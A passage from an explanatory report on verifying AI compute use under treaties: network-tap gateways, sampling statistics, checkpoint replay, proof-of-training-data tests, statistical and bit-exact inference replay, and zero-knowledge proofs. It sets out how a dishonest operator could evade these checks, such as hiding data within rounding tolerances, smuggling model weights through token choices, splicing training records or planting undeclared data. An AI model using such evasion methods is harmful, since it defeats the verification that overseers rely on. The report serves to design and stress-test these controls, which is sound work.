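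The manifest can come in two versions, a private one with full detail for the sealed computers and a public one with labels as plain as "file download". Either version is only the company's claim, but it is far more specific than the declaration and so easier to disprove. A verifier can find little to test in "Medical model, 29 days", but an entry linking 4,000 fingerprints to lung scans from a named hospital is false if the data turn out to be something else.

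Under Cankaya's rules, a company that cannot produce data matching a fingerprint fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate.

The verifier can also use new software to check the data behind old fingerprints, for as long as the company keeps that data. A company that cheats would therefore have to guess what future software might detect. These later checks matter most for verifying purpose, which today's software is poor at assessing. Cankaya treats checking whether a model is on an approved list as clear-cut, but deciding whether its output shows a forbidden use as a judgement call. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is secretly putting an approved model to a forbidden use.

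Taps suit inference better than training. When a model answers questions, the questions and answers cross the outer cable, where a tap can record them. During training, most of the traffic stays on the internal network, so a tap on the outer cable would record the medical dataset going in and the finished weights coming out, but little of the 29 days in between. Cankaya's options for training are to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or to tap the internal networks as well, which carry so much traffic that the taps would probably have to sample it. With only an outer tap, the verifier would still depend on the company's committed checkpoints for the middle of the run.

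Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a company with 100,000 chips answering users without a break would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate uses pessimistic assumptions, and better data management could cut the volume by orders of magnitude. Privacy is a harder problem, because the company could no longer honour the no-record agreements that some customers pay for, even though the verifier never reads their questions directly.

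### A recorder that neither side has to trust

A tap handles everything the company wants to keep secret, and the verifier relies on it to capture all the traffic. A tap built by the company might skip some of that traffic, while one built by the verifier might leak secrets. A chip that both sides trust could address both risks, but nobody knows how to make one for rivals at this level. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

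Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side use its own processors and see the other's output. Their gateway uses optical splitters, which at their simplest are two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light continues down each. A splitter has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The verifier's processor computes the fingerprints and sends them out through a splitter, which gives the company an identical copy. Because the company has the same traffic, it knows what the fingerprints should be and would notice any addition.

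Splitters alone would not stop the company from hiding messages in ordinary-looking traffic. Some fields in a packet's header have to be unpredictable for security reasons, so whoever picks their values could use them to encode a message. The gateway overwrites these fields with numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

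The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule. A device belonging to the company does the same for the fingerprints sent to the verifier, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not changed them.

The gateway fingerprints the contents of packets but not their headers, so a fingerprint fixes what left the building but not the address it went to. To check the "recipients" line of the medical declaration, a verifier would need customer records as well, which come from the company.

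Cankaya and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the contents. First, a fingerprint of a single token would be as easy to guess as that of a short declaration, because there are only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Fingerprinting a hundred packets at a time solves this. Second, and more seriously, a dishonest operator could hide data in the small differences that the verifier has to tolerate when it re-runs a model. They estimate that in the worst case a 200,000-chip cluster could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to extract a terabyte-sized model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway has not yet been tested in hardware, and it is useless if the operator has any other way to get data out of the building.

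### How many records to check

Opening every record would be slow and intrusive, so the verifier opens a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false. A record picked at random is then true with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *n* of them, the probability that all are true is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of finding at least one false record is whatever remains:

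*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1% of records false, 300 checks all come up clean with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the operator 95% of the time. For other small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives the number of checks needed for 95%. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
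| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the job, so three hundred checks work as well on a billion records as on a million. This is the main reason people think verifying the largest jobs could take little effort.

But the guarantee is stated as a fraction of the job, and a small fraction of a huge job can be a lot of computing. One per cent of the medical run is 69,000 chip-hours, or all 10,000 chips for about seven hours. Cankaya gives the example of a 200,000-chip fleet that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of those requests (17 million) broke the rules, 3,000 checks would very probably expose it. If only fifty did, the same number of checks would find one of them less than once in 100,000 audits. Sampling is therefore good at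 detecting a large secret use of the machines but very poor at detecting a forbidden use that needs only a few answers.

The formula also assumes that the verifier chooses at random. The operator must be unable to predict or influence the choice, so it has to commit to its records before the draw. Every part of the job also needs an equal chance of selection. If one false record covers a week of work and thousands of true ones cover a few seconds each, a draw by record will probably miss the week. Drawing by chip-hour fixes this. No method of drawing can select work that left no record.

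The formula also assumes that a check never misses. If a check recognises a false record only with probability *q*, then *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *q*. When 1% of records are false and *q* is one half, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of catching a false record, and the verifier needs about 600 to restore the chance to 95%. For a fingerprint comparison, *q* is practically 1. For a reviewer deciding whether a job served medicine, it could be far lower. If reviewers recognised one misdescribed job in twenty, they would need about 6,000 checks to reach 95%, and if they also wrongly flagged one honest record in a thousand, they would flag about six honest records along the way.

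Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A cover story that fools a reviewer once will probably fool the same reviewer every time, in which case extra checks add almost nothing. The numbers in the table are sound for the measurable lines of a declaration and most of the inspectable ones, but not for the purpose line.

### An operator that fears being caught

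A 95% chance of detection can be enough against the operator Shavit assumes, which breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in their 2007 paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries* because the two standard assumptions suited few real situations. Cryptographers had assumed either that a dishonest party follows the rules but snoops, which is too trusting, or that it will do anything, which made protection too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell argued that companies, politicians and diplomats often fall in between and will cheat if they expect to get away with it.

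Their definition gives each protocol a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties catch a cheating party, whatever method it uses. In their own protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens one at random to check it, so ε is one half. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to nine tenths. A party that cheats without being caught may still get everything it wanted, because the definition only requires a minimum chance of detection.

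Cankaya applies this to AI treaties, where cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a secret training run were worth $100 million to a company, a 95% chance of detection would deter it with any penalty above about $105 million. At a 10% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Repeated cheating is also more likely to be caught. A company that cheats every month, with a 50% chance of being caught each time, has one chance in 4,096 of going undetected for a year.

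Deterrence fails if an operator expects to gain more from a false declaration than any penalty could take away. For example, a government might accept near-certain exposure if it believed that a few months of secret work would give it a decisive military lead before it was caught. Deterrence also weakens if the operator can plausibly blame a mismatch on faulty equipment, because being caught then does it much less harm.

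A party that detects cheating may still be unable to prove it to others. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) points out that covert security in its original form does not let the victim prove to a third party who cheated. Asharov and Orlandi later added that ability. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes their version, in which the honest party obtains a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check and that reveals none of the honest party's private data. A treaty would need something similar, because governments are unlikely to impose sanctions on one rival's word. Signed fingerprints partly meet this need, since a company accused of withholding a record can clear itself only by producing data that match the fingerprint. They help much less when the accusation is that a record's stated purpose was false, because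 the governments deciding on sanctions would have to see the confidential data to judge.

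## Re-running a small random sample of the job

A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a record since the operator committed to it, but it doesn't show that the recorded computation took place. The verifier can check that by replay, which means re-running part of the job from the recorded inputs and comparing the output with the recorded one. Training and inference need different kinds of replay because only training is a single long chain of steps.

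### Replaying training between two checkpoints

Checkpoints divide a training run into segments. To replay a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, runs the declared code on the recorded data batches in their recorded order, and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. It can replay segment 700 without replaying the first 699. Each checkpoint must include the optimizer state, which summarizes earlier gradients, as well as the weights. With Adam, a common optimizer, that state is twice as large as the weights.

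Suppose the medical company from the sample declaration splits its 29-day run into 1,000 segments, each lasting about 42 minutes on 10,000 chips. If each segment's checkpoint takes up two terabytes, storing them all requires about two petabytes, or roughly €36,000 of hard drives at the prices in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate. The verifier picks 30 segments at random. Replaying them takes 3% of the original computation, or 208,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about nine days.

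If the company has falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, a random sample of 30 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only one segment is false, the probability is 3%, and raising it to 95% would take 950 replays. A single false segment can still matter a great deal, because a record that splices together parts of two different runs is false only at the join but omits everything the real model learned before that point. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that require little enough computation to run on every segment.

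The verifier also has to decide how close a match must be, since small rounding differences make even honest replays drift. One common measure compares the size of the mismatch with the distance that training moved the weights during the segment:

error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

Here *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the replayed result, and the double bars stand for distance. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the replay ends 0.2 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 2%. Raising the allowed error reduces the risk of false accusations but leaves more room for falsification.

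### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

This kind of replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers keep their checkpoints and the order of their data so that they could later prove they had done the training. A thief with only the finished weights could try to work backwards to a plausible training history, but Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computation as training. Their scheme was also meant for firms that hire outsiders to do part of a training run and want to check that the work was done properly.

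The argument assumes a forger who wants to save money. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that a government instead faces an operator that trained the model, knows its true history and might pay twice the original cost to hide it. By then, other researchers had also found ways to fool the original checks.

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips and collect the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator must supply a "training transcript" of the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights, and the verifier replays parts of it in a trusted cluster. Shavit thought it plausible that a false transcript leading to the same weights would be very hard to construct, but he left the proof as an open problem. He also suggested that the verifier keep some of its tests secret,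 as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. An operator would then have to commit to a false transcript without knowing every test it would face.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this outline into working tests called proof-of-training-data. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. They then created several kinds of forged records and checked which tests exposed them.

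### Cheap tests for every segment

The main test works because a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The model's prediction error is called the loss. Its memorisation of a text is its average loss on held-out material minus its loss on that text. If the model averages a loss of 3.0 on held-out pages and has a loss of 2.8 on a page from the declared data, its memorisation of that page is 0.2.

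In the GPT-2 run, memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when the updates get smaller. Invented checkpoints did not show this pattern. In a spliced record, memorisation of all the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join, and the weights changed much more there than in an ordinary segment.

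The same measurements also give an upper bound on how much declared data the operator left out. The verifier measures how much memorisation of each held-out text rose during the segment and finds the value that the lowest 10% fall below. If the operator had skipped all the data it declared for that segment, about 10% of that data should fall below the same value. If it trained on everything, almost none should. If 4% does, the operator skipped at most about 40% of the segment's data (4% divided by 10%). This estimate separated honest GPT-2 segments from ones with even small omissions.

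These tests need only about 1% of the data, and Choi and colleagues estimate that they use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any replays. A verifier could therefore test all 1,000 segments of the medical run and replay only the suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

Memorisation tests do not work for undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which texts to try. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the memorisation results did not change, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment and replay failed to reproduce them. Random replay should also catch additions spread across much of a run. A modest addition to a few segments could escape both the weight check and random replay, so the method cannot yet find a small amount of prohibited data or behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in the model. This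 is its most serious weakness for checking purpose, because the medical company could pass every test after adding a little non-medical material.

### Random starts, random order and ordinary code

If the operator constructed a second training run that ends at the same weights, every segment of that false history would replay correctly. It might do this by choosing convenient starting weights, or by designing or ordering the data to push the weights in a particular direction. To defend against both, Choi and colleagues require the operator to compute a fingerprint of the entire dataset together with a random number. A public procedure then uses the fingerprint to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. The operator therefore cannot design data to steer the model, because it does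 not know what the weights will be when it trains on that data.

The training code could also be dishonest. A program that simply loaded prepared weights instead of learning them would replay perfectly. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier accept only code with the form of gradient descent, in which a short rule updates the weights using nothing but gradients. They write the gradient for step *i* as

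*g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ))

where *X*ᵢ is the batch of data, *f* is the model with its current weights, *L* is the loss and ∇ means taking the gradient. The verifier connects these parts itself, keeps each one isolated from the rest and can recompute the gradient with a different program that it already trusts. The update rule might have to fit into 10,000 characters. Most of the remaining suspicion then falls on the model code and the loss function, which an AI reviewer could examine for anything odd. Some operators would have to write a second, slower version of their code to meet these requirements.

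Reinforcement learning weakens the defence based on data order, and this gap has become more important as developers have come to rely on the method. In this kind of training, the model generates answers, receives a score for each one and learns from the results. The operator cannot fingerprint or shuffle the data before the run because the data does not exist yet. By the time it does, the operator knows the current weights, which is knowledge that random ordering is meant to deny it. If the data arrives in large batches, the operator can compute a new order for each batch, but this does not help when every few steps depend on the model's latest answers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data. Since generating answers is inference, the verifier could replay a sample of that work too.

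### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

To replay inference, the verifier runs the declared model on a sample of recorded prompts and compares its answers with the recorded ones. Even an honest operator may fail a simple comparison, because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

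For each value it computes, an AI chip splits thousands of numbers into groups and adds up the groups in parallel. The grouping depends on the chip's design, the software version and how many prompts the chip is processing at once (the batch size). Different groupings can round differently, so a busy server may calculate slightly different numbers from a quiet one for the same prompt. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this in models that turn text into lists of numbers. On graphics chips, changing the batch size moved individual values by about 10⁻⁷ at 32-bit precision and 10⁻⁴ at 16-bit precision. Repeated runs under the same conditions were identical.

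Such differences usually have no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, a change in a late decimal place can change which one the model picks, and that choice then affects every later token. In one experiment, other researchers sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely token.

### Matching answers statistically

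*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for these differences and tests whether they are too large to have an innocent cause. At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. Any disagreement about the token must then come from the scores.

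The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together and gets the scores for every position in a single pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again, and it stops one changed token from disrupting the rest of the comparison. At each position, the verifier subtracts the total of the operator's token from the highest total. If "chest" has a total of 12.30 and "lung" has 12.31, the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain why the operator's model picked "chest". A token with a total of 4 would leave a gap of more than 8, which rounding could not explain.

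Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this method could detect an operator secretly running a compressed version of a model, perhaps to free up chips for other work. More than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. The method separated honest batches of text from those produced with 4-bit compression almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of the method, which compares condensed copies of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it cannot check how the operator chose the tokens.

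The method worked less well when the verifier and operator used different chips. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a small change in the amount of randomness. Using the same chips and software restored its accuracy, and other ways of combining the scores also helped. Relying on matching chips would be awkward in a treaty between rivals, because the verifier may not trust the operator's kind of chip.

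Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the same scores to limit how much information a thief who has taken over a server could hide in a model's answers to smuggle out its weights. A logging system records each prompt, answer and seed, an isolated server replays a random sample, and a security team investigates large discrepancies. The thief can hide information only at positions where more than one token is acceptable, and a choice between two tokens can carry one bit. Rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the checks would cut the usable hidden capacity to less than 0.5% of what it would be without them, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

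The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 0.01 (1%) in one place and as 0.01% in another. If a verifier sampled 3,000 answers of 600 tokens each, the higher rate would produce about 18,000 false flags on individual tokens and the lower rate about 180. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this work with statistical tests designed to remain valid whenever the verifier decides to stop.

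### Matching answers bit for bit

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. In tests on Nvidia chips, repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as the chip model, the weights, the split of the model across chips, the software and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few programs in which parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finish. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the operator needs to log only that one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

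The verifier does not need the same type of chip that ran the job. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. It exactly reproduced the internal values of the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. These included 71 million values from the part of the model that relates words to each other, on an input of 4,000 tokens.

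| | Karvonen and colleagues | Rinberg and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Tokens or condensed internal values | Tokens and the number of acceptable alternatives | Every bit of the internal values |
| Models | Three, with 8 to 30 billion weights | Four, with 3 to 30 billion weights | Several families for repeated runs; Qwen3-4B for imitation |
| Honest runs flagged | Limit set at 1% | 1% or 0.01% | None under matching conditions, apart from the exceptions above |
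| Extra work for the operator | Recording seeds; a few bytes per token for internal values | Recording prompts, answers and seeds | Recording the batch size and the fixed settings |

Imitating a chip is slow, but the verifier only has to do it for a sample. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, sent to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. A sample of that size would very probably expose an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records. Replaying it within a day would take about three high-end processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many once the overhead of imitation is included. The verifier would therefore need only a small room of computers, even to check an operator with 100,000 AI chips.

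With bit-exact replay, any difference also means that one of the recorded facts is wrong. Statistical matching allows small discrepancies, so an operator can blame them on rounding, and a dishonest one can hide messages within the tolerance. Exact replay could even reveal an undeclared prompt processed alongside declared ones, because the extra prompt increases the batch size and may change the rounding in the declared prompts' results.

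However, this last signal is unreliable. In Cankaya's tests, the batch size did not affect how the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results for shorter prompts. The contents of the other prompts never affected the numbers. An operator could also use software that gives the same results for every batch size. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that such software slows it down only slightly. This software makes replay easier, but it also removes any trace of extra prompts from the numbers.

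Cankaya has not yet extended the imitation program to models that send each token through only some of their parts, a design most frontier models now use. Repeated runs of several such models matched exactly, and Cankaya expects the extension to need no new kinds of arithmetic. The case for bit-exact replay is already strong when both sides have the same chips, but replay across different chips still depends on imitating each new chip and software version.

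### Exact replay for training

Training is harder to repeat exactly, because computing gradients and combining them across chips more often means adding numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can use operations that add in a fixed order instead, and Cankaya notes that they already tend to do so in frontier training because it makes runs more stable and easier to reproduce.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses exact training to settle disputes between companies that a customer has hired to do the same training job. If their results differ, the companies compare fingerprints of their checkpoints to find the first training step on which they disagree, then compare fingerprints within that step to find the first operation with different results. A referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and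 learns which company is wrong. The customer gets the correct result if at least one of the companies is honest.

Using Verde to check a frontier training run would at least double its cost, since a second company would have to repeat all the work. Verde's search could still be useful after an ordinary replay fails, because the operator and verifier could narrow their disagreement to a single matrix multiplication, which would leave much less room to argue about faulty equipment.

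Verde works only if every company gets identical numbers, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that always adds in the same order. On an A100 chip, the library made training a one-billion-weight Llama model take 67% longer and adapting an eight-billion-weight model take 126% longer. It works only at 32-bit precision and on one chip at a time, while frontier training uses lower precision and thousands of chips. Srivastava and colleagues propose an alternative that does each calculation at higher precision and records how it rounded the doubtful cases. According to Arun and colleagues, this method makes training take 20% to 40% longer and produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

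Arun and colleagues consider proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data suitable for low-value tasks at best, because neither offers a rigorous guarantee. Choi and colleagues don't claim one, and describe their tests as an opening proposal. A verifier that only needs to deter cheating can work with imperfect tests, especially if it keeps some of them secret. The larger problem is that Choi and colleagues tried their tests only on models with at most a billion weights. Nobody should rely on these tests for a treaty until someone has tried to defeat them on a model of the size the treaty covers.

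### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay shows that the declared program, given the declared inputs, produces the recorded output. If the operator committed to its records in time and the verifier chose the sample at random, the replay is also strong evidence that most of the declared computation took place. It is weaker evidence of how much computing the operator used. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could exaggerate its declared work to account for chips it was using for something else. They suggest that verifiers look for near-duplicate jobs and unnecessary calculations, and ask for intermediate results as well as final ones.

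A replay cannot show why the operator ran the program. Suppose two companies train on the same lung scans with the same code and the same seed, one to help hospitals and the other to make a component for a weapons project. With exact replay, their weights would be identical and both companies would pass. Somebody still has to judge what the code and data were for, but replay gives that person good reason to believe the company really used that code and data.

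## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware in place of re-running

Replay requires an operator to put its code, data and weights on computers that the verifier trusts, which is awkward if they are secret. The operator could instead provide a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, or use a chip that signs a certificate of what it ran. Producing a proof takes an enormous amount of computing. Signing a certificate takes almost none, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, which a proof doesn't require.

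### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training and inference is matrix multiplication. Suppose an operator claims that *AB* = *C*, where all three are 10,000 by 10,000 matrices. Computing each entry of *C* takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so repeating the work takes about 2 × 10¹² operations.

In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test. The verifier picks a list *r* of 10,000 random numbers and checks whether

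*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about 2 × 10⁸ operations, and the test does this three times. That makes 6 × 10⁸ operations in total, about 3,300 times fewer than the full multiplication takes.

For example, if *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the operator reports 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the check catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the column containing it is multiplied by zero.

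If the verifier fills *r* with random zeros and ones, a false *C* passes at most half the time, and twenty repetitions cut that to about one in a million. The verifier can lower the chance further by working modulo a prime *p*, which means keeping only remainders after division by *p*, and drawing each entry of *r* at random from the *p* possible values. If *C* is false, some row of *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, only one value of the entry matching that number makes the row's product with *r* zero. A false *C* therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*, so one test is enough when *p* is near two billion.

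Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that Freivalds' test rejects honest results on real AI chips, because the two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Allowing a tolerance would let small falsifications through. The verifier could convert everything to very large whole numbers, but by the paper's estimate each operation would then take about 121 times as much work in its proof system. The exact product would also differ from the chip's rounded one, so the rounding would need a separate check. Freivalds' test would work directly on training done in 8-bit whole numbers, but no frontier developer does all its pretraining that way.

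### From a quick check to a zero-knowledge proof

Another drawback of Freivalds' test here is that the verifier must hold the matrices, one of which usually consists of the model's weights. Interactive proofs avoid this by having the operator commit to the matrices and then answer random questions from the verifier, which are hard to answer consistently if the result is false.

For matrix multiplication, many systems use a method called sumcheck. It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial, written with a tilde, that equals the matrix at the matrix's own positions and also has values in between. Changing one entry of the matrix changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so one random position (*u*, *v*) is a good test of the whole product:

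*C̃*(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *Ã*(*u*, *i*) *B̃*(*i*, *v*)

For the matrices above, the sum has 10,000 terms, and 14 binary digits are enough to number them. The operator states the total, then sends a short formula for how the total depends on the first digit. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total, replaces the digit with a random number, and moves on to the next digit. Each round halves the number of terms, so after 14 rounds a single product remains.

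If the operator stated a false total, it has to send a false formula, which agrees with the true one at only a few numbers. The verifier's random number is almost certainly not one of them, so the operator still has a false total to prove in the next round. At the end, the operator has to show that the last product matches its committed matrices. It does this with a commitment that lets it prove one value of a polynomial without revealing the others.

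For steps that are not multiplications, the operator usually proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

If the operator also masks the numbers it sends, the proof becomes zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The operator can produce the proof alone by taking the "random questions" from a hash of everything it has sent so far. Anyone can check the resulting file, which is called a zk-SNARK if it is short and quick to check.

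Suppose the medical company from the sample declaration uses its model to answer a hospital's question. The company has already committed to the model's weights, and the verifier has the prompt, the answer and usually the model's general design. The proof shows that the committed weights produce that answer from that prompt, without revealing the weights or any intermediate values.

### What it costs to prove an answer

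The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* project built zkLLM, the first zero-knowledge proof system for language models with up to 13 billion weights. On one A100 chip, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip can run the pass itself in under half a second, so the proof took well over a thousand times as long. The verifier checked the 188-kilobyte proof in about four seconds. Committing to the weights took another 16 minutes, but the operator does that only once per model.

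zkLLM proves a slightly different calculation from the one a chip normally does, because it converts the weights to whole numbers. This barely affected how well the 13-billion-weight model predicted text, but occasionally the converted model will choose a different token from the original.

Proving has since become faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports figures from Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100. zkLLM's result is equivalent to about 2.5 tokens per second, for a smaller model on an older chip. Attestable's system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of the model's context window. At launch, the company had not named its proof system. This matters more than the speed, because outsiders cannot judge whether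 a proof is sound without knowing how it works.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a zk-SNARK system that lets a provider prove that each response came from the model it committed to. One possible use Anthropic lists is checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

A much faster method provides a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to a record of the model's internal values and then reveals the values along a path through the network. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier's check took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The method assumes that a substituted computation would leave noticeably different values along the path. This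 may well hold if an operator swaps in a cheaper model to save money, but it is less safe to assume if the operator is a government that has studied the test.

### What it costs to prove training

Proving a training step takes more computation than proving a pass through the model, because the proof must also cover the gradients and the change in the weights. The Waterloo group's system took about a minute per update for a network with ten million weights. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates in sequence would take nearly three years, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times the original computation.

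*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a property of the finished model instead of its training. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as a score on a type of medical question, and reveals the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the score without showing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and sequences of 512 tokens, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. This time does not depend on how long the training lasted.

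This suits the performance line of the medical company's declaration very well. The three hospitals could keep their diagnosis test sealed until the company has committed to its final weights, and then get proof of the 85% score. The same method could show how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it predicts a particular forbidden document suspiciously well. But the proof doesn't show how the company trained the model or how much computing it used.

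### A plan to prove frontier training

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proofs of frontier training are nevertheless within reach, provided the operator proves only small random parts of the run. Their design uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple computer and produces a proof that it followed its instructions. It works in three stages:

1. **Before training,** the operator publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and a full description of the training procedure. The description itself stays private.
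2. **During training,** the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps separately fingerprint the traffic between servers, so the operator cannot invent a whole run on paper.
3. **After a challenge,** the operator re-runs the chosen step on its own chips and feeds the results into the virtual machine. The virtual machine proves that these numbers match the earlier fingerprints, and that a random selection of them follows from the declared calculation, including the chip's rounding.

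This is still replay, but the operator re-runs the computation and the proof replaces the trusted cluster. The verifier doesn't need to have the operator's kind of chip or see the code.

The virtual machine saves computation by checking only 4,605 random entries of each multiplication's result, which may have tens of millions. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰.

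Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worked out the costs for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. They suggest ten such proofs over the run, along with about 10,600 smaller ones, for a total of $326,000. Making training exactly repeatable would cost more. In their tests, it slowed a seven-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%. With the fingerprinting, they forecast a total overhead of 2% to 10%, which is far below a factor of 500,000 but still above the 1% that Shavit guessed operators would readily accept.

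The operator could also bind itself to limits before the run starts. Every step proof would then carry a running total of the computation,

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *F*(step *t*), with *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*(max)

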